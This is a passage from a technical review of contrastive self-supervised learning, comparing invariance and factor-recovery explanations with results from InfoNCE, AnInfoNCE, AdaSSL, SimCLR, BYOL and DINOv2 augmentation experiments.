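Zaliaduonis and colleagues study when all the factors can be recovered with their distances intact. Their *diversity condition* requires that, for almost every $w$, the partner has some chance of landing in every region of the factor space that has positive probability overall. The von Mises–Fisher distribution meets this condition because its density is positive everywhere, but the condition fails if the views always share a factor.

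They proved that the true factors then no longer minimise InfoNCE. Split $w$ into $u$, which is the same in both views, and $v$, which varies, and consider an encoder that shrinks the varying part:

$$h_\lambda(u,v) = \frac{(u,\lambda v)}{\lVert (u,\lambda v)\rVert}, \qquad \lambda < 1.$$

Partners share $u$, so shrinking $v$ brings them closer. If $u$ and $v$ each make up half of the squared length of $w$, and the two versions of $v$ are 60 degrees apart, the similarity of the partners rises from 0.75 at $\lambda=1$ to 0.78 at $\lambda=0.9$. Shrinking $v$ also makes the points less evenly spread, which raises the uniformity term. For a slight shrinkage, the gain from similarity is proportional to $1-\lambda$, while the uniformity term rises more slowly because it is flat at its minimum, where the points are evenly spread. Some distorted encoder therefore always has a lower loss than every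 encoder that recovers the true factors up to a rotation.

The distortion reduces exactly those factors that change between views. Zaliaduonis and colleagues present the theorem as a failure to recover the hidden factors, but it also shows that InfoNCE favours invariance when the augmentations allow it.

Their experiments confirm this for three-dimensional factors on a sphere, with five different generators. They used a generic encoder network, a temperature of 0.3 and batches of 2,000. The numbers are $R^2$ values for linear regression. In the right-hand columns, the views always shared the first factor.

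| Generator | All factors vary, InfoNCE | One factor fixed, InfoNCE | One factor fixed, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (factors shown directly) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Rotation in patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

An $R^2$ of 0.06 is surprisingly low, since recovering a single factor perfectly would already give 0.33. With 2,000 candidates and this temperature, an encoder that is perfectly invariant and perfectly uniform has a loss of about 5.70, and the generic network reached 5.71 when it received the factors directly. This suggests that the network had become almost completely invariant to the two factors that varied and had spread the values of the remaining one over the whole sphere, presumably along a winding curve from which a linear regression cannot recover it.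 An encoder built to invert the generator recovered the factors with an $R^2$ of 0.99, but its loss was higher, at 6.06.

The contrast with von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulation probably arises because their encoder had five outputs for five content factors, so it had no spare dimensions to fill.

#### What the corrected loss guarantees

The correction by Zaliaduonis and colleagues draws all negatives from images that share the anchor's fixed factors. In practice these are further views of the same image. Every rotation of the true factors then minimises the loss, provided that $\tau = 1/\kappa$. But as they point out, other encoders minimise it too. For example, an encoder may rotate the varying factors by a different angle for each value of the fixed ones. This doesn't change the loss, because the anchor is compared only with candidates that share its fixed factors.

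Some of the tied solutions discard information. If the fixed factor is a single number $u$, the encoder $(|u|, v)$ also minimises the corrected loss, because it preserves all dot products among images with the same $u$. But it gives the same output for $u=0.5$ and $u=-0.5$. If the sign of $u$ separates dogs from cats, a probe on this encoder does no better than chance.

The results in the table are consistent with this account, since recovering only the two varying factors gives an $R^2$ of 0.67 and the generic network reached between 0.60 and 0.65. The loss that fixes the geometry of the varying factors thus lacks the main strength of contrastive learning, which is telling different images apart. Zaliaduonis and colleagues describe this loss as a theoretical diagnostic, not a replacement for InfoNCE. In their experiments, an encoder suited to the generator worked better than the correction.

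#### CIFAR-10

A ResNet-18, a ViT and a plain fully connected network, each with about 11 million weights, were trained on CIFAR-10 using SimCLR. All three were most accurate with the full set of augmentations. The ResNet-18 beat the ViT, and the ViT beat the plain network, in every setting. The gap between the architectures widened when cropping was left out. The plain network did almost as well with cropping alone as with the full set.

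Zaliaduonis and colleagues read this as support for diversity, since more augmentations change more factors. The invariance account predicts the same ordering, because more augmentations also remove more irrelevant detail. Even the full set of augmentations never changes the object's class, so if class is one of the factors, the diversity condition fails in all three settings and SimCLR succeeds where the recovery theorem does not apply.

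### Factors that change by different amounts

The diversity condition only requires a nonzero chance of change, so in principle augmentations can satisfy it and still almost always preserve the label. For example, a dog could become a lorry in one pair out of a million, which would hardly affect a probe. The theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues requires much more, because the partners have to spread equally in every direction.

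Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, studied the case in between, where every factor changes but some change more than others. They simulated ten factors, five of which varied more between views. All densities were positive, so the diversity condition held, yet InfoNCE recovered the more variable factors with an $R^2$ near 0. Diversity alone is therefore not enough for standard InfoNCE to recover every factor.

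Their remedy, AnInfoNCE, replaces the dot product with a weighted squared distance and learns one weight per output. They proved that it recovers the factors up to rotations among those that vary by the same amount. On images of digits from a generative model whose ten factors all varied by different amounts, it reached an $R^2$ of 99.7%, against 77.4% for InfoNCE.

Natural pairs, such as neighbouring video frames, also make more factors vary. Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, argue that such pairs need a more flexible model of what changes. A car in one frame may turn left or right in the next, and no single predicted position fits both. Even if the factors vary by equal amounts everywhere, mapping a flat factor space onto a sphere stretches some regions more than others. The spread between paired images then depends on the image,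 and a plain dot product cannot express this dependence.

AdaSSL infers from the two views an extra variable that describes the change between them. It uses this variable to shift one view's representation towards the other's, and a penalty keeps the variable from simply copying the target representation. Under this principle, called structural invariance, the shifted representation should match the other view's, while the original can keep the factors that changed.

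They tested it on rendered images of a teapot with ten known factors. To make a natural pair, they drew two sets of factors and randomly copied some values from one to the other, so every factor sometimes changed and sometimes stayed the same. Linear regression recovered the factors with these $R^2$ values:

| Training | Augmented pairs | Natural pairs |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| AnInfoNCE | 0.37 | 0.82 |
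| AdaSSL (best version) | – | 0.93 |

The choice of pairs mattered far more than the choice between InfoNCE and AnInfoNCE. This is good evidence for the recovery account's advice when the goal is to recover every factor.

### One augmentation and two labels

Colour jitter changes an image's colours and leaves its shapes alone. Under the invariance account, this is ideal for a shape label, but under the recovery account, a factor that never varies may come out distorted. For a colour label, the invariance account predicts failure. According to the recovery theorem, colour would survive if it varied only around its original value and shape varied just as much. But since jitter leaves shape fixed, the theorem of Zaliaduonis and colleagues also predicts that the encoder will suppress colour. Both accounts therefore predict a problem with colour labels, but the invariance account implies removing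 the jitter, while the recovery account implies making shape vary as well.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues ran much of this test on rendered images of seven objects, using SimCLR's loss and a ResNet-18 with eight outputs. An object's class is its shape, and guessing gives 14% accuracy. They used $R^2$ to measure how well hue could be predicted.

| Difference between views | Class accuracy | Background hue | Object hue |
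|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 42% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Large crops | 28% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 97% | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Hues changed in the renderer | 100% | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The results for the colour labels fit the invariance account. Background hue can be decoded perfectly after training with crops, but is lost after training with colour distortion. Some information about object hue remains, probably because object hue in this dataset depends on the class and the surroundings.

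When only the hues changed in the renderer, the shape class was always readable, although no pair ever differed in shape. A label can thus be easy to read without the variation that the recovery theorem demands. Colour distortion applied to the finished image also leaves shape unchanged, but it gave only 42% accuracy. The label's invariance was not enough, because the encoder could satisfy the loss with other invariant features. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, since distorting pixels creates colour combinations that the renderer never produces. The result also depends on the setup, as Rusak and colleagues got 90% with InfoNCE when they trained the same type of network on the same dataset with colour jitter alone.

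A cleaner test of the two accounts is to improve the recovery of all factors, keeping the images and augmentations the same, and see whether the class becomes easier to predict. Rusak and colleagues tried this on natural images by replacing InfoNCE with AnInfoNCE. Because the true factors are unknown, they tested how well a linear classifier on the frozen encoder could detect changes such as altered brightness or hue, where chance accuracy is 50%.

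| Dataset and loss | Class accuracy | Average accuracy in detecting changes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet, InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet, AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

The encoders that kept more information about the changing factors were worse at classification, by nine points on ImageNet. This should not happen if recovering all the factors is the reason for good classification. Rusak and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between real augmentations and the distribution that their theorem assumes. On the rendered objects, they could replace the augmentations with changes to the true factors. AnInfoNCE then recovered more factors than InfoNCE ($R^2$ of 0.94 against 0.24 with nonlinear regression), and both classified perfectly. So recovering more factors need not hurt classification, but in this test it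 did not help either.

The two accounts disagree most when the label varies between partners, and none of these experiments includes that case. The closest test, by Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues, uses CelebA, a collection of face photographs with labelled attributes. The test's natural pairs differ in some of the attributes that the probe later predicts. The table gives the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for the layer before the projection head.

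| Training | Weak augmentation | Strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, two views of one photograph | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| InfoNCE, natural pairs | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| AdaSSL, natural pairs | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Letting the attributes vary doubled the score with weak augmentation. With strong augmentation, it slightly lowered the score for InfoNCE, and AdaSSL only made up the difference. Variation in the label's factors is thus less harmful than the invariance account suggests, and it can help a great deal when the augmentations are too weak to remove easy shortcuts. With strong augmentations, recovering the hidden factors has almost no advantage on this task.

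## Measurements of invariance and overlap in trained networks

Researchers can measure how invariant a trained encoder is by comparing its representations of an image and an altered copy, without first deciding between the two accounts. Overlap is harder to measure because nobody can list every view of every photograph. Existing measurements of overlap disagree.

### Three encoders with different augmentations

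Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, trained three ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that takes its negatives from a queue of recent batches. The default encoder used the standard augmentations of crops, mirroring, colour shifts, greyscale conversion and blur. The spatial encoder used only crops and mirroring, and the appearance encoder used only colour shifts, greyscale conversion and blur. For comparison, they included a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels and another with random weights.

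They altered 1,000 ImageNet validation images in 18 ways, most of them with 256 settings, and compared the altered copies with the originals. To stop a component common to all images from making all representations look similar, they subtracted the average representation and rescaled the rest so that all directions were uncorrelated and had equal variance. The cosine similarity $s$ of two rescaled vectors is 1 if the encoder is invariant and about 0 on average for unrelated images, so $1-s$ measures the discrepancy between original and copy relative to that between unrelated images.

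| Alteration | Default | Spatial | Appearance | Trained with labels | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hue | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mirroring | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Rotation | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Blur | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Crop | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The encoders mostly became invariant to what their augmentations changed. The appearance encoder's output barely changes when an image loses its colour, while the spatial encoder's output changes more than an untrained network's. Invariance also extends to related alterations. The spatial encoder never trained on rotated images, but its output changes much less under rotation than that of the other two.

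The default encoder's invariance lies between that of the specialised encoders for 17 of the 18 alterations. Four other methods trained with standard augmentations, BYOL, SwAV, Barlow Twins and DINO, also fall between them in spatial and appearance invariance. Ericsson and Gouk conclude that increasing one kind of invariance in an encoder reduces the other.

In absolute terms, the default encoder is far from invariant to crops, even though it was trained on them. Its similarity of 0.19 corresponds to a discrepancy 81% as large as that for unrelated images. This is partly because the test was harsher than the training. Test crops kept as little as 6% of the picture, against at least 20% in training, and the strongest test blur was ten times as wide as the strongest training blur. The measure also weights every direction of the representation equally, whereas a linear probe can work well with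 a few stable directions. The encoder may therefore still have invariant features, but the low average similarity rules out all views of a photograph sharing one point at the layer the probe reads.

The second measure, Mahalanobis distance, is the length of the difference between the rescaled vectors. It gives nearly the same ordering for most alterations but not for crops, where the network trained with labels has the smallest distance (57.4), followed by the default encoder (58.7) and the spatial one (59.4).

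### Real changes of viewpoint and lighting

Moving around an object changes its image in ways that no crop or colour filter reproduces exactly, so Ericsson and Gouk also compared real photographs of the same thing under different conditions. For 1,000 objects photographed from different angles, the average similarity between two views of one object was 0.88 for the spatial encoder, 0.77 for the default and 0.64 for the appearance encoder. For 250 textures photographed under lamps of different colour temperature, the order reversed, with 0.78 for the spatial encoder, 0.97 for the default and 0.99 for the appearance encoder.

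One result contradicts the simple grouping. When a spotlight moved around an object, the spatial encoder was the steadiest (0.90, against 0.79 for the appearance encoder), although it never trained on lighting changes. The scenes were dark, so each spotlight position revealed a different part of the object, much as a crop does.

Ericsson and Gouk also used a nonlinear regression to predict the true settings of rendered scenes from each encoder. The spatial encoder predicted the object's colour with an $R^2$ of 0.93, against 0.56 for the appearance encoder, and the spotlight's colour with 0.91 against 0.22. The appearance encoder was better at predicting the object's rotation, with 0.79 to 0.84 around the three axes, against 0.62 to 0.67. The spatial encoder still contains much of the information about orientation that its training encouraged it to discard.

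### Recognition and pose tasks

The invariance explanation implies that an encoder helps with a task if the task's labels have the same invariances as the encoder. To test this, Ericsson and Gouk fitted linear models to the frozen encoders' features on six tasks. The top three rows of the table give accuracy, and the others give $R^2$ for predicting positions in the image.

| Task | Default | Spatial | Appearance | Trained with labels | Untrained |
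|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, objects | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Caltech101, objects | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Flowers, species | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 300W, facial landmarks | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| CelebA, facial landmarks | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Leeds Sports, body pose | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The extreme cases fit the explanation well. Colour matters for telling flowers apart, and the appearance encoder does no better on them than an untrained network. Cropping or mirroring a photograph changes the position of an eye or a mouth, and on 300W the spatial encoder does worse than an untrained network. The default encoder, which was chosen for its performance on object recognition, has an $R^2$ of only 0.47 on 300W. The evidence for opposite preferences comes mainly from the two face datasets, since the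 spatial and appearance encoders are within the margin of error of each other on body pose.

Measured invariance is a poor guide to accuracy, however. On all three recognition tasks, the default encoder beats both specialised ones, although the spatial encoder is more invariant to crops and the appearance encoder is more invariant to colour. The network trained with labels does best on all three, but its similarity under hue changes is 0.64, against 0.93 for the default encoder. High accuracy therefore does not require the representation as a whole to be invariant, though a network trained with labels cannot show that a contrastive encoder could do without colour invariance.

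Ericsson and Gouk also found that networks more invariant to spatial changes tended to do better at recognition, while those more invariant to colour and texture changes tended to be better at predicting positions. These correlations are based on only five networks, including the untrained one.

Concatenating the outputs of the default, spatial and appearance encoders gave the best average over the six tasks, 0.71, compared with 0.69 for three separately trained default encoders. Most of the gain came from 300W, where the mixed representation reached 0.65 and the three default encoders 0.52. A linear model can ignore directions it does not need, so adding a less invariant encoder does little harm to recognition performance.

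### Invariance to the particular object

A label such as "car" stays the same when the view of a car changes and when a different car replaces it. In *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) measured both kinds of invariance with a score based on single units of the representation. They set a threshold for each unit so that it fires on as many images as one class contains. For each class, they found the ten units that fire most reliably on varied images of that class. The score is 100% if all ten fire on every such image.

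They applied it to tracked objects in videos with varying occlusion, to the turntable photographs that Ericsson and Gouk also used, and to photographs of different objects of the same category taken from the same angle. The table includes PIRL, a contrastive method that crops more heavily, and several MoCo-v2 encoders trained on 118,000 video frames. Some of these encoders were trained with positive pairs of frames at least 40 frames apart, and some of those also used pairs of image regions tracked through the video.

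| Encoder | Occlusion | Viewpoint | Other objects of the class | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 80.9% | 89.5% | 66.1% | 76.5% |
| MoCo-v2 | 84.2% | 85.2% | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| PIRL | 84.5% | 85.8% | 53.0% | 63.6% |
| MoCo-v2, a tenth of ImageNet | 84.0% | 80.4% | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| Video, single frames | 81.7% | 81.6% | 43.8% | 30.3% |
| Video, pairs of frames | 79.9% | 83.9% | 43.0% | 29.3% |
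| Video, pairs and annotated tracks | 81.5% | 84.8% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Video, pairs and automatic tracks | 83.3% | 85.0% | 48.8% | 36.5% |

Contrastive encoders trained on ImageNet are more invariant than a network trained with labels only to occlusion. Purushwalkam and Gupta attribute this to cropping, which produces images of partly hidden objects. The encoders are less invariant when one object is replaced by another of the same class. Contrastive training treats such objects as negatives and pushes their representations apart.

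Across these eight encoders, the rank correlation between invariance and ImageNet accuracy is 0.40 for occlusion, 0.69 for viewpoint and 0.90 for other objects of the same class. Training on pairs of video frames raised the viewpoint score by more than two points, but accuracy fell slightly, along with the score for other objects. The 0.90 correlation is partly built in, because a unit that fires on many different cars and rarely on anything else is a car detector, which a probe can use directly to recognise cars. Still, augmentations do not directly train the invariance that correlates most strongly with accuracy.

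The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. On the same turntable photographs, Ericsson and Gouk found MoCo-v2 more invariant to viewpoint than the network trained with labels (0.77 against 0.64), while Purushwalkam and Gupta found it less invariant (85.2% against 89.5%). The first score averages over the whole rescaled representation and the second uses only the ten best units, so a network with a few very invariant units and many less invariant ones gets a low first score and a high second score.

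Whether cropping preserves labels, the second of the three claims behind the invariance explanation, depends on the collection of photographs as well as on the augmentation. Two crops of an ImageNet picture usually show parts of one object, but two crops of a living room may show a sofa and a refrigerator. Purushwalkam and Gupta trained MoCo-v2 on 118,000 photographs of whole scenes, and again on the same number of single objects cut out of such photographs. The encoder trained on single objects classified objects cut out of other pictures better, with a mean average precision of 75.3% against 71.9%. On uncropped test photographs the encoder trained on scenes did better, 64.4% against 59.6%, perhaps because it could use the surroundings.

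*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues, 2025) found the same loose relation between accuracy and invariance in other image and speech encoders, where models with similar downstream performance differed substantially in measured invariance. The representations of contrastive image encoders changed less under JPEG compression than those of networks trained with labels or by filling in masked parts of an image, even though SimCLR was not trained with JPEG compression. SimCLR's representation was also poor for predicting hue and saturation, which its augmentations change.

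*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a reason why accuracy cannot determine invariance in networks trained with labels. Its construction changes a network's representation and the classifier on top together, so that every prediction stays the same while the measured invariance changes. For example, adding a coordinate that the classifier gives zero weight can make the representation less invariant without affecting any prediction.

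### How much the views of different images overlap

The main evidence for overlap in real images is a CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They made 20 views of each image in a random subset of the test set, passed the views through a pretrained encoder, and linked two images if their closest views were similar enough. With the mildest crops, most images had no links. Accuracy was highest for the crops that linked images almost only to others in the same class.

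The experiment changes only the crops, so it is good evidence that crop strength matters. It is weaker evidence that shared views are the reason, because milder crops also leave simple cues, such as exact colour patterns, that make partners easy to match.

To measure overlap without labels, Zhang and colleagues introduced the average confusion ratio (ACR). For each view they compute the distance $d_{\text{in}}$ to the farthest other view of the same image, and the distance $d_{\text{out}}$ to the nearest view of any other image, both in the encoder's representation. The ratio is the share of views for which the other image is at least as close:

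$$\text{ACR} = \Pr\big(d_{\text{out}} \le d_{\text{in}}\big).$$

ACR measures whether images come close to each other compared with the spread of their own views, which is a weaker property than overlap. Zhang and colleagues incorrectly state that, with unlimited views of all images, ACR equals the share of images that have a view in common with another image. Suppose representations are points on a line, and the views of one photograph lie evenly between 0 and 10 and those of another between 12 and 22. The photographs share no view, but ACR is 40%. The view at 10, for example, counts as confused because it is only 2 away from the other photograph's nearest view and 10 away from the farthest view of its own photograph.

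This partly explains the conflict with the image-identification test, in which Saunshi and colleagues found that a network could nearly always tell which of 5,000 images of one class a view came from. If two cars have similar tyres, an encoder may place close-ups of the tyres near each other even though they differ in scratches and lighting that a network trained to identify images can use. Both measurements can therefore be right, because the identification test detects any remaining difference between views, while the other measurement detects only differences that the encoder represents.

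The harder problem is that estimating overlap with a pretrained encoder is circular, because the estimate already contains the grouping that overlap is supposed to explain. Contrastive training makes an encoder represent less of what changes between views, and the encoder may place images of a class together for reasons unrelated to shared views, such as the inductive bias of a convolutional network. The links in the CIFAR-10 experiment would then appear even if no two images shared a view. Measuring distance in pixels would avoid this circularity, but two photographs of similar tyres may differ in almost every pixel, so it would probably find almost no overlap. Any useful notion of "nearly the same view" needs a network or a person to decide which differences count, and that brings inductive bias back into the explanation.

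The earliest proofs assumed that views are independent given the class. Zhang and colleagues measured how far real views depart from this assumption, using a method that does not depend on links between images. With a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, they estimated that two views of one image occur together 3.8 times as often as they would if the assumption held. This figure is only a rough indication of the violation's size, because the method treats cosine similarities as if they were probabilities.

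### Predicting accuracy without labels

If the measured quantities really drive generalisation, they should predict a probe's accuracy before anyone trains the probe. ACR alone does not. At the start of training it keeps rising as crops get stronger, whereas accuracy rises and then falls. Zhang and colleagues found its change during training more informative. With very weak crops, ACR starts low and soon drops to zero, because telling images apart is easy. With suitable crops it starts high and declines gradually. They therefore define the average relative confusion

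$$\text{ARC} = \frac{1-\text{ACR}(f_{\text{final}})}{1-\text{ACR}(f_{\text{init}})},$$

where $f_{\text{final}}$ is the encoder after 200 epochs and $f_{\text{init}}$ the encoder after one epoch.

Suppose, for example, that ACR falls from 5% to 0% under weak crops, from 90% to 30% under suitable ones, and from 90% to 85% under excessive ones. ARC is then about 1.05, 7 and 1.5, respectively. ARC is high only when the task is hard at the start and training solves it. The ratio becomes unstable when ACR starts near 100%, since raising the initial value from 98% to 99% doubles ARC.

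Zhang and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with each of six augmentations alone, and then with crops and colour shifts of many strengths. ARC and linear accuracy rose and fell together in all the comparisons, and again on ImageNet. The agreement weakened at high accuracy. There, aggressive augmentation sometimes produces a view that resembles another image more than the one it came from, and a single such outlier can change the maximum or minimum distance.

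Versions of ARC that replace the maximum and minimum with averages or medians are less sensitive to outliers. Over 33 augmentation settings on CIFAR-10, a generalised version of ARC had a correlation of 0.954 with linear accuracy. An older label-free test, which trains a small classifier to recognise how far an image has been rotated, reached 0.905. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because Zhang and colleagues tried six variants on the same kind of settings. They also used the same ResNet-18 throughout on CIFAR-10, so the high correlation shows that ARC can rank augmentations for a given network, but not that it would detect failures caused by changing the network.

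Accuracy is much harder to predict across different networks. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared seven label-free measures with the accuracy of linear classifiers on 260 vision models. The most reliable measure was intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many coordinates are needed to describe the representations near any one point. Models with lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of −0.60 on CIFAR-100, −0.63 on ImageNet and −0.76 on a flower dataset, but only −0.18 on scenes and −0.21 on satellite images. The relation also depended on the architecture and the training method.

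Their study measures uniformity, the other half of the contrastive loss, by comparing the spread of the representations with an even spread over the sphere. This measure correlated only weakly with linear accuracy, never more strongly than −0.30, where a negative sign means that a more even spread goes with higher accuracy. For a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image, the correlation was between −0.36 and −0.60. None of the seven measures compares altered copies of an image, so the study does not show how well invariance would predict accuracy across so many models.

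*Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) does show invariance and accuracy moving together, though in a different kind of network. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and their internal representations depend on the noise level. The paper measured how much these representations vary between noisy copies of an image relative to how much they vary between images, much like the positive-pair discrepancy with its yardstick. Across several datasets, classification accuracy was highest at the noise level where this ratio was lowest. Because only the noise level changes, while the network and data stay fixed, a close match is more likely here than in a comparison of 260 unrelated models.

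Even within one training run, closer agreement between views does not guarantee a better representation. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained encoders with LeJEPA, the method without negatives, on synthetic images with three known factors. The two views shared all three factors and differed only in random graininess. In nine of ten runs, a linear regression on the encoder recovered the factors well, then abruptly got worse and never returned to its best level. Meanwhile the loss, which includes the disagreement between views, kept falling. By eight of the eleven label-free signals that Kakati tracked, the runs that declined looked better than comparable runs that did not. The checkpoint with the lowest loss had an $R^2$ a median of 0.21 below that of the best checkpoint.

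The decline disappeared when the two views shared their energy but only part of their shape, which is the kind of variation to use according to the recovery account. Kakati could not check whether contrastive learning has the same problem, because an encoder trained with SimCLR's loss learned nothing from these images.

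## Experiments that change or remove the augmentations

Measurements on trained encoders can show that invariance and accuracy occur together. To find out whether one causes the other, researchers have to change the augmentations and retrain.

### The early ablations

An ablation repeats training with one part of a method removed. In an ablation of SimCLR, Chen and colleagues tested seven kinds of alteration, singly and in pairs. They always cropped both copies of a photograph, then applied the alteration under test to one copy only. With cropping alone, a linear probe reached 33% accuracy on ImageNet, and no other single alteration did better. Cropping plus colour distortion reached 56%, the best of all the pairs. They attribute the gain to colour distortion stopping the network from matching two crops by colour alone.

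Making the colour distortion eight times as strong raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels on the same distorted images from 77.0% to 75.7%. Colour distortion therefore does more for SimCLR than supply extra training images.

The effect of changing or removing augmentations depends on the loss. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced BYOL, compared it with SimCLR on ImageNet, training the same network for 300 epochs with each method.

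| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 67.9% | 72.5% |
| Without colour distortion | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Random crops only | 40.3% | 59.4% |

BYOL, which has no negatives, trains one network to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on another view. A contrastive network need not learn other features once colour separates the images in a batch, whereas BYOL can lower its loss by predicting anything that the copy's output contains. This is the proposed reason for BYOL's smaller drop, but the experiment does not test it directly. *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022) reduced the dependence on colour distortion further. On CIFAR-10, BYOL lost 3.4 points without colour distortion, but only 0.61 when it also had to predict how far an image had been rotated. Colour distortion therefore helps partly by blocking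 a shortcut, and other training signals can do the same.

### How much two views should share

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, compared such results by the mutual information between two views, which is the number of bits by which seeing one view reduces uncertainty about the other. They propose that the best views for a task share the information that determines the label and nothing else. If the views share less, the representation misses some of that information, and if they share more, it includes irrelevant detail. Accuracy should therefore rise and then fall as the views share less information.

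*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* reports experiments that varied how much information two views of an image share. In one, pairs of 64 × 64 patches were cut from high-resolution photographs, and the offset between the patches was increased from 64 to 384 pixels in each direction. Accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10 peaked at an offset of 128. On ImageNet, accuracy peaked when the smallest allowed crop covered 20% of the image, and it also peaked at an intermediate strength of colour distortion. With a stronger set of augmentations, chosen to reduce the information the views share while keeping what the task needs, a ResNet-50 reached 73.0%, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR.

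Nobody can measure the mutual information between views of a photograph exactly, so Tian and colleagues estimated it as $\log K$ minus the InfoNCE loss, where $K$ is the number of candidates. With $K$ fixed, the estimate rises by as much as the loss falls, so their curve of accuracy against estimated mutual information shows that accuracy peaks at an intermediate loss. The estimate also depends on the network, so they changed only the views within each comparison.

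Their most direct test of what an encoder keeps used synthetic videos of a digit moving over a photograph. One view was a short clip. The other was a single image that shared chosen factors with a later frame, with the remaining factors random. Linear classifiers then predicted the digit's class, the background's class (ten classes each) and the digit's position.

| Shared between views | Digit error | Background error | Position error (pixels) |
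|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |
| Trained with labels | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 |

Random guessing gives an error of 90% on the two recognition tasks. When the views shared one factor, the encoder learned that factor and mostly lost the others, as the invariance explanation predicts. The loss, the kind of network and the images stayed the same, so the choice of pairs must have caused the difference. The explanation does not fully predict the row with all three factors, where the digit never changed between views but the encoder learned the background and almost nothing about the digit.

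Reducing the information that views share also fails if nothing keeps the class recognisable. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to recolour images so that the views shared as little information as possible. Starting from red, green and blue channels, accuracy on STL-10 was 82.4%, with large differences between runs, against 81.5% without recolouring. Starting from a format that already separates brightness from colour, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.3%. When they used 5,000 labels to keep the class recognisable in each view, accuracy was 86.0% with the first format and 87.0% with the second.

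Real augmentations probably fall far short of the ideal of views that share only the label. In the identification test by Saunshi and colleagues, one view was nearly always enough to pick out its source among 5,000 images of the same class. Two views of such an image therefore share about $\log_2 5000$, or 12, bits in addition to the class, which accounts for only 3.3 bits on CIFAR-10. Although these views carry far too much irrelevant detail by the proposed standard, SimCLR learns the classes well from them. The rise and fall of accuracy is a solid finding, but a peak could also appear where an augmentation has just removed the easiest shortcuts and has not yet damaged the label.

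### Separating invariance from the number of training images

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) point out in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* that an augmentation both trains the model to be invariant to a change and creates more training examples from the same images. Suppose training tints one view of a dog green, leaves the other alone and pulls their representations together. This trains the model to be invariant to colour. It also adds a green dog to the training data, and a differently tinted one the next time the photograph is used. Supervised learning uses augmentation for the second purpose.

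Their experiments use DINOv2, a self-distillation method. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network on a different view of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. There are no negatives. A second loss, called iBOT, hides some patches of a view from the student, which has to reproduce the teacher's output for them. Each image supplies two large crops and eight small ones. Moutakanni and colleagues compared four ways of making these crops:

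- **Original** gives each crop its own random colour changes, greyscale conversion, blur, mirroring and solarisation (which inverts bright pixels).
- **Shared** draws one random combination of these alterations per image and applies it to all crops of that image. Other images get other combinations.
- **Crop + Resize** uses random crops of varying size and shape, stretched to a fixed size, and no other alteration.
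- **Crop** scales every image to 256 × 256 pixels and cuts out windows of 224 or 98 pixels, which removes the random zoom as well.

Original and Shared produce equally many different images, but only Original requires the network to ignore colour differences between two crops. Crop + Resize doesn't require this either, and it produces fewer different images than Shared. Comparing Original with Shared therefore tests the effect of learning to ignore colour, while comparing Shared with Crop + Resize tests the effect of having more images.

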